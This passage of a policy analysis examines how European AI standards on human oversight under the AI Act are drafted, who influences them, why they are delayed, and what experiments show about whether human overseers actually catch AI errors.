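Kris Shrishak has said on the record that company policies served as first drafts. There is also some documentary evidence that a company can influence a European draft before JTC 21 discusses it, by editing a similar international text. In autumn 2024, JTC 21's chair published a progress table in which more than a third of the standards under development had a high or very high similarity to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those ISO/IEC texts had a named editor, and six of the editors were company representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

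An editor has to write down what the group agrees on, and the group can reject the result, so a draft's similarity to an ISO/IEC text does not show that it matches the policy of the editor's company. According to an anonymous expert, JTC 21 went through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and departed from it where the AI Act required something else.

Hardly anyone disputes that the time and resources needed to take part favour large companies. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that these companies usually have more resources than non-profit organisations, even when the non-profits do all they can. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described collecting comments and attending meetings as a full-time job. An anonymous non-profit member waited nine months for access to documents. ISO and IEC do not automatically admit the four EU-funded stakeholder organisations to their committees, and Dornier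 said that following the work there as well would require doubling their resources.

Corporate Europe Observatory also objects to technology companies hosting and sponsoring meetings. Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a plenary meeting in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission answered that the national body chooses the venue and that a university in Bath hosted the plenary after Dublin. Hosting a meeting probably helps Microsoft's reputation, but it is weak evidence that anyone changed the text of a standard.

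### What the funded stakeholder organisations can do

Small Business Standards (SBS) provides the convenor of Working Group 2, one of the most important working groups in JTC 21, which develops the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory itself argues that convenors in SC 42 have significant power because they determine when a group has reached consensus. By the same reasoning, SBS has considerable power in JTC 21, which suggests that large companies do not control the committee completely.

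That power has limits. When the campaigners published their findings, a Microsoft employee was the editor of the quality management standard in the same working group. SBS also represents firms, and a start-up that sells recruitment software may want a cheap oversight clause as much as Microsoft does. SBS's leadership shows that large companies do not control everything, but not that workers or job applicants are well represented.

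ETUC leads the Inclusiveness task group, which it set up with SBS in January 2023. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has since provided a co-chair. The group meets monthly, and its active participants include a few industry representatives and the Commission. After the questionnaire, it proposed measures to improve participation. It also reviews a public newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), whose December 2025 edition states that it does not represent the official position of the bodies it covers.

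This task group deals with who takes part, not with the wording of clauses, which ETUC and ANEC try to influence elsewhere. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC takes part in several. ECOS, the environmental organisation, mostly follows from a distance. Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and the non-profit Algorithm Audit.

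EU grants help to pay for both the technical work and the effort to widen participation. The European Commission gives these average yearly amounts:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The total is about €4.2 million for all four organisations' standards work, not only AI. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system found that EU money offset most of their costs, but that long procedures, the cost of attending and a lack of skills still made participation difficult. Separate EU grants support individual experts and the recruitment of people from academia, small firms and societal organisations.

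Of the four organisations that receive grants, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives the smallest, though it has perhaps the most direct interest in human oversight. It is the only one of the four whose job is to represent workers assigned oversight tasks by their employers, such as a recruiter with one afternoon to review 400 applications. None of the four can vote on the finished draft.

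Civil society members told the campaigners that they were making a difference in the working groups. Dornier was more cautious and wanted to see whether their gains would remain after the votes. Both could turn out to be right about the oversight standard, because during the public enquiry a national body can ask for changes to wording that a working group spent months negotiating.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

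While finishing its investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote to the Commission in December 2024, and two of its representatives met officials in January 2025. In May it requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not doing enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The complaint relied on two rulings in which the EU's top court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

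The Commission answered the request for documents on 28 August. It said it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The campaigners could have asked for a review but did not.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and a list of documents to inspect, including the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members. Anjinho observed that the drafters would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also challenged the Commission's January 2025 statement that it was not responsible for the content CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. She found this position hard to reconcile with recent case law.

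The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, complaining that the quotation was incomplete because the same statement had mentioned the Commission's power to review finished standards. But it also accepted responsibility for "detailed monitoring" of the process, a phrase from one of the court rulings. This commitment was probably the inquiry's most concrete result, because later critics can hold the Commission to it.

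The Commission conceded little on the campaigners' main proposals. Besides objecting to the expert-group rules, it argued that publishing the membership or working documents might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. That is an odd reason to keep the membership secret, since people buy standards for their contents.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that its reply clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness but left important transparency issues open. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness, and how it would handle requests for documents about unfinished standards.

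In its decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation, and made a series of suggestions on transparency. The headline of its notice published two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasises the suggestions over the formal finding.

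The published summary of the decision does not show which count of JTC 21 was correct. The Commission's proposed new standardisation regulation would widen participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times. However, the public would not learn who the other participants are just because more small firms took part.

### SC 42, IEEE and NIST

Even less information is available on who takes part in international AI standards. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked at SC 42, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it. The convenors of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Unnamed people active in both committees said that large technology companies were almost the only participants at the international level.

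The campaigners found no recent figures on participation in ISO and IEC. They cite a 2004 study of ISO standards in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. The study predates SC 42 by 13 years, and its share for industry and consultants is no higher than the campaigners' own figure for JTC 21. It supports the claim that civil society is weaker at the global level, but it cannot show that large technology companies run SC 42.

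Some independent evidence comes from two Oxford researchers, Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They chose people who write standards in the established bodies, people who work for competing organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use the standards. They thought that standards-makers alone would be too favourable to their own institutions. One interviewee remarked that some standards-makers see ISO as the solution to every problem.

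The interviews focused on standards for reducing harmful bias in large language models, so they are only indirectly relevant to human oversight. Interviewees said the international bodies had a strong reputation, robust procedures and broad international representation. They identified four main problems: participation, low adoption, disputes over values, and the speed and complexity of the technology.

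The praise for representation and the complaint about participation can both be right, because SC 42 can have delegations from dozens of countries while many of the delegates work for a small number of companies. ISO's rules are designed to balance countries, so a committee can follow them without balancing the companies that sell AI against the people AI affects.

Roberts and Ziosi chose interviews partly because so little public data exists on who proposes and drafts standards. The interviews show what experienced people believe about the process, but they cannot measure how common each belief is because the sample was chosen for variety. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that the traditional bodies keep to well-established problems and partner with newer, faster organisations on the most advanced technical questions. One of the newer organisations they discuss is the Frontier Model Forum, an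 industry consortium, so their plan could give AI developers a larger part in drafting than they have now, depending on the partner.

IEEE is more open about names. Its finished standards list the members of the working group and of the group that voted. When people join a project as individuals, the list usually omits their employers, so a reader has to look up whether an engineer works for a university or a robot manufacturer. Affiliations are clear in projects whose members are companies.

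Outsiders can comment on NIST's drafts but do not write them. The agency reported receiving about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations on drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework, and it published comments on its website. Readers can therefore compare what a company asked for with what the agency wrote, which nobody outside JTC 21 can do for the European drafts. Large companies can still afford to prepare longer and better comments than a local charity can, and readers cannot tell from the comments why NIST's staff accepted one suggestion over another.

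### Whose interests an oversight clause would serve

Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission document disputes over quality management and the definition of risk. Neither describes a participant changing a clause on human oversight.

ISO/IEC's definition of risk affects oversight because Article 14 ties the strength of oversight to risk. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against "opportunity and profit", and that nobody in ISO/IEC's AI committee, SC 42, had challenged it until the question arose in the European committee, JTC 21. Under that definition, the seller of a tool that ranks job applicants might have treated the cost of a recruiter's extra hours as a risk to set against the harm of wrongful rejections. The European process worked against an approach that suited large companies, whatever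 JTC 21's makeup.

The seller of a hiring tool benefits if the oversight standard lets it pass most of the checking to the customer through the instructions for use. The employer has to pay for that checking and would prefer a tool that needs less of it. The recruiter needs enough time to check the tool's ranking and the authority to disagree with it. Job applicants want a competent person to read their applications, but none of the four funded organisations exists to represent them. Equality bodies can speak for some applicants through Equinet, mainly on discrimination.

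These interests conflict most directly in the part of prEN 18229-3 on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, especially its limits on residual risk. A stricter limit would require the seller to reduce more of the risk in the product, leaving less for the recruiter to handle. National bodies commented on that clause during the public enquiry. Even if CEN and CENELEC released the comments, they would be listed only by country. A reader might learn that Germany had asked for a looser limit, but not which member of the German committee had first proposed it.

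## Why the standards come late and what the delay changes

The oversight standard was about a year and a half overdue when national bodies commented on the draft in autumn 2026. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines for it, and the EU had postponed the legal duties it is meant to support.

### Two missed deadlines

The European Parliamentary Research Service lists the Commission's requests and deadlines. SC 42's own project on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is a useful comparison because it began three months after the first request.

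| Date | European standards for the AI Act | ISO/IEC 42105 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request, with a deadline of April 2025 | |
| August 2023 | | SC 42 starts the project |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act | |
| December 2024 | | Ballot on a committee draft opens |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts | |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline | |
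| June 2025 | The Commission renews the request, with a deadline of August 2025 | |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline | |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures | |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties | Twelve-week ballot on the full draft opens |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the quality management standard, and the oversight draft goes to public enquiry | Still in development |
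| October 2026 | The Official Journal carries the first reference, to the quality management standard | |

The first reference came about 41 months after the first request and was for the quality management standard, not the one on human oversight. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision on it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC announced the published standard in July, although some sources give October as the publication date.

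The quality management draft went to public enquiry around the start of November 2025. It was adopted a little over eight months later, and its reference was published in the Official Journal another three months after that. At that pace, the oversight standard would get its reference in about July 2027, less than five months before providers' postponed duties begin. This estimate may be optimistic, because companies have run quality management systems for decades and have much less experience of overseeing AI.

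ISO/IEC 42105 reached its twelve-week ballot 27 months after SC 42 started work, while the European oversight draft took 38 months from the request to reach the comparable stage. SC 42 had the easier task because it was writing guidance that did not have to satisfy a particular law. Even so, it took 16 months to reach the committee-draft ballot, and after 40 months there is still no public record of a finished text. Some of the European delay would therefore probably have happened without the AI Act.

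### Where the time went

Most of the delay came before the national bodies could vote, while the experts looked for wording that no important interest would oppose. Voting accounts for little of it; the German enquiry on the oversight draft lasted two months. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, most of whom have other jobs. One officer told Corporate Europe Observatory that only about five members of a large national committee write anything. If so, a busy quarter at a single company could hold up a draft.

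The drafters also started before the law was finished. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, which reproduces the renewed request, notes that the Commission's 2023 request covered the technical areas of the proposed Act. The final Act appeared 14 months after that request. The Commission took another 11 months to adjust the request and then gave CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks to meet the new deadline, which probably no one expected them to do.

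In July 2026 Parliament and the Council changed the law again, narrowing the definition of a safety component and moving most of the rules for AI in machinery into separate legislation. These changes hardly matter for a recruitment tool, but a standard that covers every sector has to account for them.

The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, took less than two years, compared with more than three for the AI quality management standard. The Commission requested standards for the act in early 2025, when the law was already final. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Besides having a finished law to work from, cybersecurity experts could build on many existing standards.

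Disagreement over content may have caused even more delay. In *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the law firm CMS contrasts the AI standards with video encoding and telecommunications standards, which mainly help products work together. Manufacturers of video equipment all benefit from a common format, even if some would have preferred another one. A company that sells a ranking tool gains much less from agreeing to a strict clause on overrides, and the clause may cost it money. CMS reports that consensus was particularly difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

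In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, the European Commission reviewed the drafts and found that this had affected their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

Such problems take more than a week of editing to fix. Experts will struggle to agree on the oversight clauses until they agree whether oversight belongs in the same document as logging and transparency. JTC 21 has since rearranged that document twice, perhaps partly because of the review, and each time it had to redefine the scope of the parts and revise the references between them.

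The Commission is partly responsible for the delay. Its request gave the drafters little beyond the words of Article 14. The JRC published its fuller account of what the standards should contain only in October 2024, 17 months after the first request, and the review of the drafts followed four months later.

But the review may also save time later. The European Commission acknowledged to the Ombudsman that when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards in other fields, they often found faults so late that it had to reject the text or send it back. It hopes to find such faults earlier by having its own officials in the meetings.

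Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the delay. Judging by ISO/IEC 42105, unpaid experts working by consensus need more than a year to bring even guidance on oversight to a first ballot, and more than two years to bring a full draft to a ballot. The unfinished law and the argument over detail probably account for much of the remaining delay.

### The emergency measures of October 2025

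The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met jointly on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Each draft would then go to public enquiry. If that vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish the standard. They wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

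The announcement does not name the six fast-tracked drafts, but CMS says they cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The oversight draft belongs to a series called the "AI trustworthiness framework", so it was probably among them.

According to CMS, several members of JTC 21 warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, and some drafters thought serious harm to standardisation was likely. The firm does not name the critics or their employers, so it is unclear whether they spoke for companies, civil society or both.

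CEN-CENELEC defended the package as a balance between timely delivery and inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. It said that the boards had consulted the funded stakeholder organisations, that the working groups would see every draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders.

The enquiry remains open, but comments may have much less effect if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote. JTC 21 will then deal with them in the next version of the standard, which it will start preparing immediately after publication. Suppose the French body approves the oversight draft but asks for a limit on how many applications one recruiter must review. That request would have to wait for the second edition, and meanwhile the first could give providers a presumption of conformity.

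A national body can still vote against the whole draft, but that is a drastic way to change one clause, and a country that helped block the standard would prolong a delay that almost everyone complains about.

The effect of the small drafting group is less clear. If only a handful of people were writing the drafts anyway, the boards mainly made an existing practice official. But the working groups, which had been responsible for agreeing on the text, now received it late, for final comments. This matters most to organisations such as ETUC, whose few experts have their best chance to influence a clause while the group is still writing it.

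The measures have had mixed success. Prickett, in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, told compliance managers to expect the quality management standard by the end of 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July. The oversight draft, however, took nine months after the boards' decision to reach the enquiry and is unlikely to be ready by the end of 2026.

### How the delay changed the law

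On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the boards met, the Commission published a package of changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The part on AI became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Parliament voted on the regulation on 16 June 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and the regulation itself is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Secondary sources disagree about when the EU adopted it. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 29 June, while the European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May, which matches no step in the process.

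The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the preamble, legislators attributed the postponement to delays in standards, common specifications, alternative guidance and the setting up of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act. Even with a complete set of standards, some countries would have had nobody ready to check whether companies followed them.

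The EU's reasons for delaying the law complicate the argument that guidance can substitute for the standards until they are finished. In February 2026, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it could issue such guidance and was not planning any common specifications. Five months later, the EU cited the late arrival of both guidance and common specifications as grounds for the delay.

The postponement will affect some products for much longer than 16 months. According to the European Union, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date may keep selling the same model without new obligations, as long as its design does not change. A ranking tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years with an override function that would not satisfy Article 14. Frequent updates limit this exemption, because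 any significant design change ends it.

Legislators also used the occasion to weaken a duty that already applied. Article 4 of the Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The Article 26 duty to give oversight to competent people does not apply to a recruiter's employer until December 2027.

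### Who gains from the delay

Companies that sell or use high-risk systems can postpone spending on compliance. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports relief among banks, which use AI to assess borrowers. The people these systems assess lose most directly. Until December 2027, the Act does not require anyone to oversee the tool that ranks a job applicant 180th, although data protection and discrimination laws still apply.

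But the late standards also made compliance a heavier burden for companies than expected, as the European Union acknowledges. In November 2025, CMS advised its clients to prepare on two tracks and to expect late changes to the drafts. Preparing this way is easier for a large bank than for a start-up with one compliance officer.

The postponement also failed to satisfy those who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. That fairly describes what happened to Article 14, since high-risk systems will have to meet its requirements later and the standard that should explain those requirements is still missing.

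Some people openly wanted the law delayed. CMS mentioned calls to "stop the clock" in November 2025. Asking legislators for more time is ordinary lobbying, which is different from deliberately slowing down a standards committee. There is no public evidence that anyone slowed a committee on purpose.

In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the companies that reportedly wanted it as the quality management standard were probably not trying to cause delay. They were asking JTC 21 to adopt a finished text, which would have been quicker than writing a new one. They may still have slowed the committee by pressing for a text that the Commission then rejected.

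Ordinary causes are enough to explain the delay. Still, a participant can slow down a consensus-based committee simply by continuing to object, and as long as the minutes are confidential, outsiders cannot tell a tactical objection from an honest one.

Parliament and the Council removed one possible motive for delay. The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and other support, up to a latest date. Legislators set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the Commission's plan, a company might have gained several months by holding up a draft standard. Now the duties begin on the same day whether or not JTC 21 has finished, and a provider with no standard to follow must work out its own way to show compliance.

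This works only if companies believe the dates. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said in 2025 that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the Act began to apply, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. If the oversight standard is still missing in autumn 2027, companies could use her argument to ask for a second postponement.

### The pace of AI and of other standards bodies

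When the Commission made its first request in May 2023, most people used AI models by typing a question and reading the answer. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose a company has a single engineer supervise dozens of such agents as they work on one piece of software for 11 days.

The engineer cannot follow every step the agents take, but can set limits, respond to alerts, read samples and test the result. The European draft has categories for alerts and retrospective review, so its basic structure could cover such work, though its details may become outdated sooner. A reaction time that works when a recruiter reads the scores could be far too long when an agent sends the rejection letters itself.

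The delay causes fewer technical problems for simpler systems. A recruiter with a ranked list of 400 applications has much the same problem as in 2023, and a clause on sampling the low-ranked ones would have been as useful then as now. The main harm here is that companies had no agreed rule to follow in the meantime.

Such a standard will always lag behind practice, because the Commission's request defines the state of the art as accepted good practice. Companies have to develop ways of overseeing agents, and other experts have to accept them, before a committee can write them down. Even if JTC 21 had published on time in 2025, the standard would have reflected methods from a year or two earlier.

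NIST has worked faster. It finished its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about two years after Congress ordered it, and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, nine months after a presidential order. One reason is that NIST's staff can settle a dispute themselves, while JTC 21 has to persuade the people who disagree. NIST also had less to settle. Its main item on human oversight is so undemanding that JTC 21 could probably have agreed on a similar sentence before its first deadline.

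IEEE has not been faster than the European bodies. IEEE 7000, its standard on values in design, took from 2016 to 2021, and IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, took from 2017 to 2024. IEEE's volunteers did not have to follow an unfinished law or pass a Commission review, so their pace suggests that consensus among volunteers is slow in itself, at least on subjects where engineers have little established practice to write down.

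### Would the proposed regulation help?

The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation is partly a response to such delays. Adach lists the present system's limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, among its weaknesses. The proposal would create a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. It would also add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, and let the Commission designate additional standards organisations.

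Involving more organisations would add people who could write drafts. If a software consortium already has a tested specification, the Commission could save years by using it. This would work poorly for human oversight, because no other organisation has a detailed set of requirements ready. A new body would have to start with the same questions about workload, automation bias and residual risk, and find experts who are not already busy in JTC 21.

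Under the plan to let companies use interim results, the seller of a ranking tool could have used the oversight draft in 2026 to support its claim to comply with Article 14. But a draft would then gain some legal weight before the national bodies had approved it. This would give even more influence to the participants with the most time and staff at the start of a project, usually large companies.

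Procedural reform cannot make experts agree on how strict an oversight clause should be. But the Commission could avoid one cause of delay, without a new regulation, by waiting until a law is final before requesting the standards. Legislators would then have to allow more time between adopting a law and applying it. The process would look slower, but companies could plan for it, and it would be better than announcing a date and moving it at the last moment.

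The proposed regulation will probably come too late for the first oversight standard. Parliament and the Council needed nearly eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus on AI, which they treated as urgent. Even at that speed, they would not adopt the new regulation before about June 2027, and they will probably take longer because it replaces the whole legal framework for European standards. By then JTC 21 should have finished the first edition and begun work on the comments it had put off until the second.

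## Whether a standard can produce oversight that works

Once JTC 21 has published the oversight standard, the seller of a tool that ranks job applicants will be able to show an inspector an override button, a training course and a page about automation bias. The employer will be able to name the recruiter in charge of oversight. These things document oversight, but they improve outcomes only if the recruiter finds applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected without overturning too many of its correct decisions.

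Legal writers disagree about how much of this Article 14 demands. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that anyone be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives more weight to the word "effectively". EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which seems to require a person to be involved in every decision. Article 14 lets the overseer stay out of routine decisions and step in when necessary. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that this can protect people better if it is done well, but accepts that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough".

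Several experiments now show how well people do this job, though most are small and few resemble an ordinary working day.

### Recruiters, bankers and a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the recruiter's job comes from the JRC and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Before that, 528 members of the public had played the applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and deciding how much of a loan to repay.

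The researchers trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left both out, which lowered accuracy in the hiring version from 91 to 85 per cent. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the tool could lead them to discriminate.

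The professionals followed the generic tool, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair tool removed the preference for women, while the generic tool turned it into a preference for men and also pushed choices against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the underlying behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the tool graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They resisted the tool, but it still shifted their decisions. A clause that only warns overseers against relying too much on a machine would not have addressed much of what went wrong.

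The study's addition task was a poor substitute for a job, and only a few euros were at stake. But the participants were professionals, and the 13 who joined follow-up interviews and workshops said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents the findings as material for future standards and recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes.

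A University of Washington team obtained a similar result with simulated AI advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five had equal credentials. They chose once without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased suggestions. Their choices reflected the bias in the suggestions. One intervention reduced this bias by 13 per cent.

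Over-reliance is easier to find outside recruitment. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians looking for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That is a share of errors, so it does not show whether the clinicians would have done better without AI.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is more worrying for anyone drafting a standard, because it tested people on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. These are the hardest questions, and the ones an alert would pass to a human. Intervention triggered by an alert is one of the three categories of measure in prEN 18229-3. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion,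 they found the correct answer only 29 per cent of the time.

### Where overseers helped

People do catch errors, and sometimes they get better at it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code was correct. In another third, it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail. In the rest, it had a "silent" defect, which passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions said that the check covered only basic functions.

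Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent) that would otherwise have gone through. After the first round they saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise. Still, the result suggests that telling overseers how they did helps more than telling them to be careful, and the professionals in the JRC study had asked for such feedback.

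Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A standard should therefore require overseers to know the work itself, which is likely to help more than familiarity with AI alone. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but a recruiter with a few seconds per application has little chance of finding an error or fixing it.

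Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of five when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. But these ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person. People who generally gave themselves higher thoroughness ratings did not check more than others, so an auditor could not use the ratings to identify careful overseers.

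A visible failure helped only briefly. People resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, reminders work best when they arrive close to the error, which is hard to arrange when nobody has noticed the error.

### When an overseer makes things worse

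In a hypothetical example, a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. An overseer reviews all 1,000, corrects 15 of the errors, and wrongly overrides 19 of the 950 correct decisions. The number of errors rises to 50 − 15 + 19 = 54. This could happen even if the overseer had the right training, full authority and a working override button, and every document was in order.

An overseer is worthwhile only if they correct more errors than they introduce. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the overseer corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions they wrongly override, the condition is *c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*). With *e* at 5 per cent and *f* at 2 per cent, the overseer has to correct more than 38 per cent of the system's errors.

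| Errors corrected | Catch rate | Correct decisions overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | – | 0 | 50 |
| 15 | 30% | 19 | 54 |
| 19 | 38% | 19 | 50 |
| 25 | 50% | 19 | 44 |
| 44 | 88% | 19 | 25 |

With the same rate of wrongful overrides, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* would have done harm in their first round and good in their second. Even with a 50 per cent catch rate, an overseer who spends three minutes on each case works 50 hours to remove six errors.

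More accurate systems are harder to oversee usefully. If a system makes only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, an overseer who wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the other 990 adds about 20 errors, which outweighs the benefit of correcting all 10 original ones. This gives some force to Laux and Ruschemeier's (2025) warning, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, that measures against over-reliance can lead people to discount good advice. They suggest that the Act, which names only automation bias, may tolerate this to preserve human autonomy. The wrongful overrides would harm the employer and the people subject to those decisions.

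Counting every error equally may also be wrong. If letting a wrong decision through does twice as much harm as overriding a correct one, the break-even catch rate falls to 19 per cent and the first overseer in the table becomes useful. A standard cannot set one pass mark for all systems, because the break-even rate depends on the system's accuracy and on how serious each type of error is. It could require the provider to state both and show that the overseer does more good than harm.

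### Checklists and experiments

The Act requires overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to treat this as a duty to print a notice. They argue that a notice is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider who never checks whether its measures raised awareness has not met that requirement. They also point out that the provider controls only some causes of automation bias, namely the interface and the instructions. Workload, training and the working environment are up to the employer, yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties.

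Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with new findings. The standard might include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They suggest that testing the actual oversight arrangement in an experiment could be a "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to require this for every high-risk system.

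The proposal would keep a standard from locking in psychological findings that may become outdated. But it does not fit well with the Commission's request, which requires drafters to reflect accepted good practice and does not require them to include experimental research. The proposal also leaves each provider to decide what the research shows. A provider could cite the JRC study to argue that its users trust machines too little, or the study of clinicians to argue that they trust machines too much. A dated list of findings that a committee revises every year or two would be less elegant but easier to enforce.

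*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of possible checklist items: the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. The overseer who raised the errors from 50 to 54 would meet all three. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode correctly. Researchers could also compare two interfaces or two ways of organising the work.

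The paper suggests combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That seems to be the wrong trigger, because a checklist can give a clear result even for an overseer who makes things worse. It would be better to require an experiment wherever an error could seriously harm someone, and to use checklists elsewhere.

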